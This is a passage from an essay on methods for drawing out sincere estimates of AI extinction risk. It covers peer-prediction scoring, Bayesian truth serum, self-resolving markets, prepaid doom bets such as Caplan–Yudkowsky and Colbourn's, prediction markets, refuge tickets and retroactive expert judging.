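The institute itself once reported a prediction about other people as a belief about the world. It gave its standing survey panel, LEAP, slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

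The two numbers can easily differ. For example, a panelist might really give rapid progress a 23% chance but think the panel is fallible, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. This panelist should put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

Nobody could work out the 23% from the 36% without knowing how much the panelist trusts the panel. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance should also answer 36% if they expect the panel to recognise it 60% of the time when it happens and to choose it wrongly 12% of the time when it doesn't.

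LEAP's actual question is about a percentage of panelists, so the best answer also depends on how errors are penalized. Suppose the same panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Under a squared-error penalty, the best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36%. Under a penalty proportional to the error, it is 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

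After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a forecast of the scenario itself, but the panel's vote will be recorded. It also argued that it is useful to know what a stubborn panelist, who would call any outcome rapid, expects more reasonable colleagues to say. The institute said the mistake had no large effect on its results because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding.

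These are good reasons to ask panelists how the panel will vote, but that prediction isn't a substitute for a panelist's own probability. The institute could have asked for both, as it had in the tournament.

### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can pay more for a minority opinion than for a popular one. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The organiser pays for accurate predictions and adds a bonus for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

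Suppose researchers say whether they think the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 10%. On average they predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. The bonus for each answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. Researchers who say yes therefore earn ln(30/20), or about 0.41, while those who say no earn ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

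The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. People who think the answer is yes usually expect more "yes" answers than people who think it is no, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Those who think it is no expect the same of "no". Each person does best by answering honestly if the others do.

Posturing can change this result. If half of those who privately think yes say "no", only 15% will say "yes". If the average prediction is still 20%, "yes" earns about −0.29 and "no" earns 0.06, so the scheme penalises people who candidly say "yes". But if people overestimate the posturing and predict that only 10% will say "yes", then "yes" earns 0.41 again. The truth serum can reward a candid minority that reciprocal scoring would penalise, but only if people overestimate how many will hide their view.

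It also needs a large group and a question with fixed options, and few people find the formula easy to follow. Most experimenters have therefore told participants only that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it depends on people believing the promise and would work just as well without the formula.

Telling people that honesty will pay often does make their answers more honest. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people making a real donation gave away 44% of their earnings, while people making a hypothetical one said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty would pay. The promise had a smaller effect in a study by Barrage and Lee, where 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. With the promise, 66% voted for the hypothetical donation, and only women and inexperienced respondents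 were affected. AI researchers might be harder to convince, since some of them would know that honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too.

### Paying against a later trader

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders without using the actual outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier prediction and post their own. After each prediction, the market has a fixed chance of closing, say 5%. The last trader's prediction then stands in for the outcome, because that trader has seen the most information. Earlier traders earn money if they moved the market towards the final prediction and lose money if they moved it away. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because the final trader knows little more than they did.

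Suppose the market stands at 10% and a trader with new evidence moves it to 20%. Under the rule that Srinivasan and colleagues use, scaled to $100, the trader gains about $8.50 if the final prediction is 25% and loses about $3.70 if it is 10%. A trader who repeats the previous prediction earns nothing, so people can't profit by all giving the same answer, which they can do under reciprocal scoring.

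Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that each has separate evidence. Neither assumption fits AI extinction well, because specialists hold very different views of the world and draw many of their arguments from the same writings. The final trader is also better informed mainly from reading the earlier predictions, so if the earlier traders were posturing, the final trader has learned their postures instead of their beliefs.

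Some traders may care more about the published figure than about the payment. In a simpler market that paid everyone according to the price on a set date, they could push the price wherever they wanted just before that date, and nobody would have a reliable incentive to push it back. A random closing time makes this harder. If 20 of 100 traders want to push the estimate up and traders arrive in random order, there is a 20% chance that one of them sets the final prediction. Adding honest traders would reduce that chance, but honest traders are harder to count on when everyone is certain that no outcome will ever settle the question.

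Such a market could still be useful if people learn more about the danger before it arrives. For example, later traders might know how fast AI systems improve, which would give earlier traders a reason to anticipate what later traders will think. The market would be biased against futures in which AI kills everyone before anyone learns anything new.

### When the group shares a posture

Lehmann finds the evidence for all these mechanisms "limited and generally weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. The players quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, and people paid a fixed fee were more honest. Lehmann adds that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took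 no effort, both of which favoured the fixed fee.

A more encouraging study tested a scheme in which people bet on their peers' answers. The scheme led to 10% more admissions of having broken safety guidance on infectious disease, something people prefer to hide. But a very similar scheme had no effect on honesty in another study.

Reciprocal scoring looks least suitable where people share a public stance that differs from their private beliefs. In Karger and colleagues' model, the best report is a weighted average of what a forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 4%. They should report 8% if the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, and 5% if it matters 15 times as much. Raising the prize would therefore make answers less honest. If people in both groups reason this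 way, the two medians will agree and look like a consensus between independent experts.

The payment could undo the benefit of anonymity. A researcher who would write 20% in an anonymous survey has a reason to write 4% if the organiser pays for matching colleagues' answers, unless the researcher expects those colleagues to be candid too.

Organisers can reduce the problem by asking forecasters to predict the answers of a group with different loyalties. An AI safety researcher paid to match superforecasters gains by repeating their usual number rather than the usual number in AI safety, so the payment rewards knowledge of superforecasters. This worked in the 2021 trial because the superforecasters had their own reason to be right about the oil price.

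The tournament avoided this problem by asking separately for each person's own probability, but people could posture in those answers as freely as in an unpaid survey. The people behind the 0.38% and 3% figures spent months on the question, mostly under usernames, which is better evidence of their sincerity than the reciprocal scoring.

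## Bets in which the skeptic pays first

Participants in the tournament had no money at stake on their own probabilities of extinction. In a *prepaid bet*, the skeptic pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if the world is still here. A pessimist who is right can spend the money in the meantime and never has to repay it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an early version of this bet. The economist Garett Jones described a simpler one in a post for Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things go well.

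### What accepting a bet implies

Suppose the pessimist receives *X* now and must repay *kX*, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years if the world survives. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom before then at *p* expects to repay with probability 1 − *p*. Repaying later is also cheaper than repaying today, because the money can earn a return in the meantime. If that return is *r* a year after inflation, the expected cost of repayment in today's money is (1 − *p*)*kX*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ. This equals the *X* received when

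*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ/*k*.

This is the *break-even probability*. Someone who cares only about the money should accept the bet if they think doom is more likely than that.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 if AI has not ended the world by then. Here *k* is 2 and *T* is about 13. If the money only kept pace with inflation, Yudkowsky's break-even probability was 50%. At a real return of 3% a year, $100 grows to about $147, and the break-even probability falls to 27%. At about 5.5% the money doubles and the break-even probability is zero, so even someone who thought AI harmless could take the bet and lose nothing.

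A prepaid bet is therefore also a loan. Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, though he thought even rates that high were vastly more likely than doomsday. At best, a pessimist's acceptance shows that their probability of doom is above some minimum, and outsiders can't calculate that minimum without knowing what else the pessimist could do with the money.

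The economist Robin Hanson had raised this objection to Yudkowsky's original proposal, arguing that such bets would only reveal interest rates. In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's version, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and wrote that he should have just said "Oops". He took Caplan's $100 a few years later anyway, partly as a joke, because he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world's survival. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump. Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

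A skeptic who could earn 3% elsewhere should have accepted Caplan's terms if they put the chance of not getting the money back, for whatever reason, below 27%. Accepting the bet therefore sets only an upper limit on the skeptic's estimate, and can't distinguish a skeptic who believes 20% from one who believes one in a million.

### Colbourn's three bets

The pessimist in the later bets is Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. He thought artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn will pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028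 to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses.

Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of receiving the doubled sum to break even, because he expected shares to earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the 3.67 years of the bet. He expected to receive 90% of the doubled sum. Since he put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, practically all of the other 10% must reflect the possibility that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

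Colbourn put the chance that doom would spare him the repayment at about 50%, and by Grilo's account his median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028. He was therefore close to breaking even, and expected to lose a little if money earned nothing in the meantime. But he expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double over the period if the world survived. Anyone who expects such returns can profit from these terms without fearing AI at all. Colbourn also thought that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He wanted the money early because he feared AI, so the bet is some evidence of his beliefs, but the formula can't be used to derive a probability from it.

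In March 2025 Colbourn made a similar agreement with a forum user, bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. In return for $5,000 given to PauseAI US, Colbourn promised $7,500, with $3,125 due in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both payments were adjusted for inflation and conditional on more than a billion people being alive. The probability of doom by January 2028 at which Colbourn would break even depends on when doom would come. It is 33% if all the danger falls before the first payment, 57% if it all falls between the two payments, and about 41% if it is spread evenly over the whole period.

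In the latest bet, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in 2026 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says that he will double his money in under four years this time. He adds that pessimists should like this bet better too, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if the world survives | Break-even at 0% real return | Break-even at 3% | Real return at which break-even is zero |
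|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 50% | 27% | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 50% | 44% | 21% |
| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 (danger spread evenly) | $5,000 | $7,500 by January 2028 | 41% | 36% | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 50% | 44% | 19% or more |

The contracts also define survival differently. Caplan wins his bets if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe him $200 even after a war with machines that left a few thousand people alive, while Colbourn would owe bruce nothing. A person who expects AI to take control of the world but leave people alive should refuse Caplan's terms, even if their stated p(doom) is high.

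Yudkowsky seems to have made one bet with no deadline. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 announcement recalls paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives it. Ignoring returns on the $10, he breaks even at a 1% chance of having to pay. He could reasonably accept if he thought such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, or that nobody would build one. He could also accept because he would hardly mind paying $1,000 if he were still alive.

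### Offers that few people took

In 2024 Colbourn wrote that he had been offering similar terms on X for nearly a year. He would take up to $250,000 and repay double, plus inflation, after five years, and one person had accepted, for about $30.

Doubling in five years is a real return of about 15% a year, three times what Grilo expected from shares. A skeptic who trusted Colbourn should have accepted the offer. But most skeptics had probably never seen it, so their failure to accept it doesn't show that they privately feared AI. Grilo himself first saw it about two months before he announced his own bet. Those who had seen it would have had to hand a stranger money for five years based on a post.

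After Grilo went first, several readers offered between $1,000 and $10,000, and another was willing to go up to six figures. By then Colbourn was also somewhat reluctant. He was struggling to find a way to guarantee repayment, and most of the volunteers came from effective altruism, while he had intended the bet for "enemies, not friends". He hoped to bet against an effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible, because beating a person who already takes the risk seriously would impress people less. His concern about who took the bet suggests that money was not his main motive.

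Caplan writes that only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him before Colbourn did in 2026. But Colbourn said in 2024 that he had already tried to interest Caplan and failed. People stake far more when either side could collect. For example, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet of $60,000 against $240,000 on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

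### Whether the pessimist will repay

Jones thought the main obstacle to a prepaid bet was whether the skeptic could trust the pessimist to repay. He suggested that for each dollar received today, the pessimist repay $2 after 12 years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. The two deals offer the same expected return only if the skeptic thinks a pessimist without collateral has a 50% chance of defaulting.

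A pessimist is more likely to default the more sincerely they believe in doom. Someone convinced that the world will end next June will have spent everything by then, and will have nothing left to repay with if the world survives. One participant in *Betting on bad futures* concluded that believing in imminent doom is evidence that a person is a bad credit risk. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that if the world is almost certainly doomed and money might help to save it, a pessimist ought to spend everything on trying, and deal with the broken promise in the unlikely event of surviving. Colbourn answered that he thought doom perhaps 60% likely, and that even at 90% he would not behave like that, because sacrificing the common good for short-term gain is how the danger arose.

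Accepting a bet also reveals less about a pessimist's beliefs if the pessimist might default. If the pessimist expects to repay with probability *g* when the world survives, the break-even probability becomes 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ/(*gk*). For a bet that doubles the money, ignoring returns, the break-even probability drops from 50% to 37.5% if *g* is 80%, and to zero if *g* is 50%.

Collateral would solve this, but several of Grilo's readers thought it would also make the bet pointless. To get €10,000 to PauseAI, Colbourn would have to set aside more than €20,000 that he would never use if he was right. He could instead have given PauseAI €10,000 directly and kept the rest. One reader argued that the pessimist should care about total spending before the end, and that a bet backed by savings adds nothing to that total.

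This objection has two decent replies. The owner of a pledged house can still live in it, so they can have both the loan and the use of the collateral. And someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% should keep savings for old age anyway, so they give up little by pledging them. Colbourn made the second reply, saying he planned to keep about half his money for the long term. The objection is much harder to answer for someone nearly certain of doom, who is also the person a skeptic would be most reluctant to trust without collateral.

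Colbourn's bets have rested mostly on his word. He had been told that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up in court. Automated contracts backed by cryptocurrency would have required collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed. The deal with bruce is legally structured as a conditional gift instead of a wager, which might make it easier to enforce, though bruce warns that this is no guarantee. Colbourn preferred to offer his public reputation as security, because he valued it more than the sums at stake. Relying on reputation makes the bets workable, but a prepaid bet then can't easily be anonymous, because a skeptic is unlikely to hand over €10,000 without knowing who has it.

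### Why not just borrow from a bank?

When Caplan announced his first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since mortgages wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. He thought the only difference was the publicity.

A pessimist who expects doom discounts a bank debt and a betting debt by the same proportion, because doom would cancel both. If the bank charges less, it is the better lender whether the pessimist's probability of doom is 1% or 90%, so a belief in doom can't explain choosing the bet. One of Grilo's readers reckoned that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 after four years, even at a high interest rate, instead of the €20,000 plus inflation he owed under the bet. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but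 the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. The extra cost of the bet was therefore smaller for him than for most people, though he also admitted that saving money wasn't his main concern.

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Borrowing has one advantage as a test of sincerity, because people can take out a loan without telling anyone and so gain no attention from it.

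But how much a pessimist should borrow depends on when they expect catastrophe. The median answer at the Summit on Existential Security was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, or about 0.4% a year if spread evenly. Even if every such outcome cancelled all debts, a loan at a real rate of 5% would still have an expected cost of about 4.6%, so the risk gives little reason to borrow. Someone who expects a 50% chance of doom within four years faces a risk of about 16% a year, which makes almost any loan a bank would offer cheap. Caplan's challenge therefore has force against people with very high estimates for the next few years, but little against most safety specialists.

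This test also assumes that people want more money before the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in 2020 that he saw about a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030, but that he didn't need extra money. He wanted knowledge and help, and didn't think he could easily buy either. If he had left a skeptic's payment in the bank, he would have gained nothing if the world ended, and would have owed more than the payment plus interest if it didn't. A person in that position should refuse the bet however likely they think doom is, so a refusal reveals very little about what they believe.

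Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), later suggested other stakes in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* He proposed paying someone who expected slower progress to promise that, if they later came to agree with him, they would say so publicly and give him a platform. He also considered paying for a two-hour discussion of the question with such a person. A pessimist could benefit from these rewards while there was still time. But a promise of public credit gives the pessimist a new reason to state a high probability.

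### Whether bets reveal beliefs at all

In 2013 a group of economists argued about whether any bet shows what a person thinks. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan quotes Tyler Cowen's view that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". The economist Noah Smith argued that an investor judges the risk of a bet, like that of any asset, by how it fits with everything else they own. Smith had himself bet against two people who each thought him a fool. He had arranged the bets so that he could not lose, so neither bet showed what he expected to happen.

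People can use bets to hedge against disappointment as well as financial loss. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. Winning would be some comfort if his years of work on them had been wasted, and if black holes did exist, he would be too proud of that work to mind losing. An AI safety researcher could likewise bet on humanity's survival, as consolation in case they had spent their career on a danger that never came.

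Hedging explains the pessimists' side less well. If the world survives, Colbourn loses both money and credibility, whereas a hedge would offset one loss with a gain. However, he expected his investments to make him richer in the futures where he would have to repay, so the debt would be less of a burden than its size suggests.

Caplan replied to Cowen and Smith with the psychological argument that most people don't manage their money as one portfolio. They follow a rule of thumb for years while their opinions change, so no one could infer their views on economic policy from the funds they own. But when they bet on inflation, they think about inflation, so the best way to learn someone's view on a question is to press them to bet on it.

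In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Alex Tabarrok agreed with Caplan, arguing that hedging every bet is expensive and that many bets concern something no market trades, such as how an expert will answer a question. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, likewise argued that bets are new assets, so they let people express beliefs they can't express through their other holdings. Tabarrok also thought that even small bets make people more careful and precise.

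Cowen compared small personal bets to supporting a sports team. A person can set aside $100 for such a bet without giving up anything that matters, and the reward is mostly pride. He also pointed out an inconsistency in Caplan's position, since Caplan claims that tiny bets show what people really think but is known for a theory that people become more rational as the stakes rise. Cowen preferred to look at whom people marry, what they spend and how they use their time.

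Tabarrok's point about precision holds up well for AI. The Caplan–Yudkowsky contract replaced "the end of the world" with a condition a judge could check, and covered uploaded minds, deliberate misuse and what happens if either man dies. As a measure of belief, though, these bets look closer to Cowen's description, because pride and publicity strongly influenced both the terms and the choice of opponent. His alternative can't separate belief from incentive either. A career in AI safety is a far bigger stake than €20,000, but it also brings a salary and colleagues who may expect a high estimate.

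Caplan later went further, writing in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they're talking about. That doesn't follow for a prepaid bet on doom, which a sincere pessimist could decline because a bank loan would cost less or because they have no use for the money. The charge might be fair to a pundit who won't bet on next year's unemployment rate.

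### The price of a bet made for show

Colbourn said that signalling was his major motive, and that it would be a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. One of Grilo's readers objected to people making bets that lose money, presenting them as statements of belief, and recovering the loss in publicity. Another reader thought the long comment thread was evidence that the bet had worked for Colbourn, even though he could have got far better terms elsewhere.

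Someone who wants publicity can still be sincere, and a public bet is good evidence of belief if it would cost a faker too much. Suppose someone privately thinks AI harmless, is certain to repay, and can earn 3% a year after inflation. In today's money, taking the pessimist's side would have cost this person about $36 in the 2017 bet, about $200 in the 2026 bet, and about €7,900 in the bet with Grilo, assuming the faker valued €10,000 for PauseAI as much as cash. Only the last is a serious sum, and a campaigner might still consider it a fair price for the attention. A commenter on Caplan's post *The Silence of the Bets* doubted that even $1,000 from a highly paid academic counts as serious.

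The skeptics also have little to lose at these stakes. Caplan has a reputation for never losing a public bet, and one reader of his 2017 post commented that winning ten safe bets would be nothing to brag about. Colbourn wanted larger stakes partly because a small bet would attract less notice.

A private choice between money now and money later avoids much of this. In 2011 the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping predicted that Judgment Day would come on 21 May, and that the survivors would suffer until God destroyed the world in October. For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues approached his followers outside a Bible study in California in the two weeks before the date. They offered each person $5 immediately or a larger amount in four weeks, and asked for the smallest later amount the person would accept. Participants made their choices privately, and the researchers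 promised not to publish individual answers. A control group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Judgment Day but not on a known date, faced the same choice.

The median Adventist wanted $7 in four weeks in place of $5 now. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred the $5 to anything less than $500, the largest amount on offer, and the other wanted $200. In the break-even formula, the money forgone replaces the repayment, so *k* is 500/5, or 100. The Adventists' answers suggest that people ordinarily want 7/5, or 1.4, times as much money to wait four weeks. The median follower must therefore have thought the prophecy at least 1 − 1.4/100, or 98.6%, likely to come true.

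This is much better evidence of sincerity than any of the AI bets. The followers had no audience, and they could not default because they never had to repay anything. The Adventists' willingness to wait shows that people trusted the researchers' post-dated cheques. A follower might still have refused the larger sums out of loyalty, much as some partisans give loyal answers when nobody they know will see them. Augenblick and colleagues varied the chance that a person's choice would count from 6% to 50%, which raised the expected loss from a loyal answer. This made no visible difference, but with only 23 people the study could have detected only a large effect. About half of those approached across the two groups declined to take part after reading the consent form. Some thought the study was too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers were probably underrepresented.

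Researchers could offer AI specialists the same kind of choice, but most of their answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should ask for only about 11% more to wait that long than an equally patient colleague who sees no chance of it. Changing the interest rate by about one percentage point a year would have the same effect, and people differ in patience by far more than that. Among the Adventists, the median answer was $7 and the average about $20, for a wait of four weeks. The test would work better on someone who claims a 50% chance of doom by 2030. They should ask for twice as much as an equally patient colleague who sees no risk, provided they have some use for the money before then.

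## Prediction markets and asset prices

A skeptic who makes a prepaid bet has to know who will repay the money. On a prediction market, the site holds the stakes, so strangers can trade under invented names. An investor who sells bonds also doesn't have to tell anyone why. Prices could therefore reflect opinions about AI that traders would never state in public.

### Where people can trade on AI extinction

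Manifold lets anyone write a question, and people trade on it in a play currency called mana. One of its larger markets on AI extinction risk belongs to James Dillard, whose page *Manifold Creator* lists the number of traders and the latest price. The page shows $4.2 million staked, but the stakes are almost certainly in mana.

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines their answers. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold for extinction as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* counts the five years from the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

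| Question | Outcome | Figure | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillard (Manifold) | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| lbiii (Metaculus) | AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| jzima (Metaculus) | Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | not given | November 2025 |
| Metaculus, after AGI | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | median 1%, mean 13.2% | 70 | October 2024 |

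The two Metaculus figures for 2100 look inconsistent, since AI is only one possible cause of extinction. Rounding could explain most of the difference, because 1.4% and 1.5% would appear as 1% and 2%. The third Metaculus question is more informative about sincerity. At least half of its forecasters answered 1% or less, so the rest must have averaged about 25% or more to produce a mean of 13.2%. They gave those answers even though the scoring favours zero, so they either meant them or didn't care about the points.

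Most real-money trading on prediction markets is on subjects other than AI extinction. Asterisk (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars a month, but that about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. A few dozen markets on AI have drawn $25 million, mostly on which company will have the best model by a certain date. People do trade on dangers they expect to survive, such as wars and bank failures. Asterisk counts 2,821 markets on such risks, with $3.8 billion in volume.

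American law is probably not the main obstacle to a contract on extinction. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (2024) summarises the federal statute, which bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and on similar activity that the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, finds contrary to the public interest. The list mentions neither AI nor extinction. A contract on terrorists using AI to kill everyone would plainly be at risk of being barred. A contract on extinction by AI in general would depend on whether the commission thought it resembled war, and it is uncertain how the commission would decide in late 2026. Gaming was on the list in 2024 and sports now dominate Kalshi, so the categories have been a weak barrier in at least one case.

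Works in Progress attributes the scarcity to a lack of customers instead, noting that Britain allows such markets but has few of them. Savers avoid prediction markets because one trader's gain is another's loss. Gamblers want a quick result: in late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Professional traders stay away when there are no savers or gamblers to profit from. Demand for insurance sustains some other long-dated markets, but insurance against human extinction would be useless because no one would be left to collect the payout.

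### Pseudonyms and thin markets

Colbourn wanted people to notice his bets on AI doom. A pseudonymous trader gets no such attention and puts no job at risk, so the main reward left is money. If that trader buys above their real estimate to alarm the public, other traders can expect to profit by selling to them. In a large market that settles soon, posturing is therefore expensive and moves the price only briefly.

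Neither protection works for extinction markets on Manifold. Nobody can expect to profit by correcting the price, for the same reasons that an extinction contract is worthless to hold, and some of the markets are tiny. *Conditional on the following events*, a set of Manifold questions about AI and extinction, shows 66% for a scenario in which an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050 and the response is inadequate. Only two people had traded on the whole set. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so a single newcomer could move a price like that a long way, and anyone who later quoted it would be reporting the result of that one person's trade.

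A pseudonym also stops protecting people once they have used it for years and their friends recognise it. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls markets of this kind "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, and such markets are worse than an ordinary anonymous poll in one respect, because people with more mana get more votes.

Two of Kendiukhov's markets can settle while everyone is alive. Traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure, or more than 90% sure, that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. This gives traders a good reason to be honest only about what they expect Yudkowsky to say, so a trader who expects him to exaggerate should bet that he will make the claim.

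### Refuge tickets and near misses

Robin Hanson suggested trading tickets to refuges, shelters where some people could survive a disaster. Cash is useless after extinction, but a place in a shelter is worth most when disaster strikes, so people who fear a disaster should pay more for one.

The price of a shelter ticket is hard to convert into a probability because it also depends on how much buyers value their lives. Suppose a ticket costs $1,000 and would give its holder a 50% chance of surviving a disaster that kills everyone outside. A buyer who values their life at $10 million breaks even if the chance of disaster is $1,000/(0.5 × $10 million), or 0.02%, while one who values it at $1 million breaks even at 0.2%. An organiser could avoid this problem by selling two tickets to the same shelter, one valid in any disaster and the other only in a disaster caused by AI. If the second costs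 a fifth as much, buyers presumably think AI accounts for about a fifth of the danger the shelter protects against, however much they value their lives.

Even so, ticket prices are hard to interpret in the case of AI. Buyers would pay nothing for a ticket if they thought AI was harmless, but also if they expected a hostile AI to find the shelter.

Stuart Armstrong's *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* makes a different objection, which would apply even if the tickets worked. A bet on disaster pays only if the disaster happens, so people who overestimate the danger lose money steadily and have less and less to trade with, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and then only if the refuges honour their tickets and people without tickets fare worse.

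Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, and someone who thinks it is zero spends 50 years selling tickets that pay out if disaster occurs. There is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that no disaster occurs and the seller keeps all the money. As long as people are still alive to check the accounts, the sellers will look shrewder than the buyers, whatever the risk was.

Armstrong therefore prefers prediction markets on near misses, an idea he heard from someone else. His examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological technology. People survive these events, and they happen repeatedly, so traders lose money whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

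Estimating extinction risk from a forecast of near misses also requires knowing how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. For meteors, this is mostly a matter of geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a meteor that crosses the circle inside the Moon's orbit at a random point has roughly a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, or somewhat more because of gravity. No such calculation exists for AI. Even if a market gave a good forecast of how many times AI systems will escape their operators' control next year, two traders who agreed on the number could still disagree about whether one escape in ten or one in a billion would end in extinction.

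### Asking judges in 2100

A market can also pay out based on what experts later decide the risk was. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that exist what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. One user asked how the market should settle if the creator dies before the poll.

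This removes the incentive to answer zero. A trader who thinks the risk is 30% and expects the experts to agree will earn most by trading towards 30%, since the experts can name any number even though humanity survived. The price was 38% in September 2025, far above the 14% on Dillard's market, as one would expect if the incentive to answer zero had been holding Dillard's price down. But this market also covers fates worse than extinction, and it had only 17 traders, who may have been unusually worried.

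In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to our survival*, experts will describe the chance of survival with a Beta distribution, with parameters *α* and *β* and an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*). They will know that humanity survived, which should make the past look safer to them than it was. To try to correct for this, the market subtracts one from *α* before it pays, because observing one survival adds one to *α*. If the experts choose an *α* of 3 and a *β* of 1, their average chance of survival is 75%. The correction lowers it to 67%, which raises the implied risk from 25% to 33%.

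The correction works only if the experts have learned nothing except that humanity survived. Suppose a trader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with an 80% chance of extinction, or easy to control, with a 10% chance, for an overall estimate of 45%. Humanity is much more likely to survive if AI is easy to control, so if humanity does survive, the chance that AI was hard to control is only 18%. If the experts by then know which case was true and answer accordingly, the trader should expect their answer to average about 23%. To answer 45%, they would have to ignore most of what happened after 2023, which few people are good at doing.

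### How fear of extinction distorts other prices

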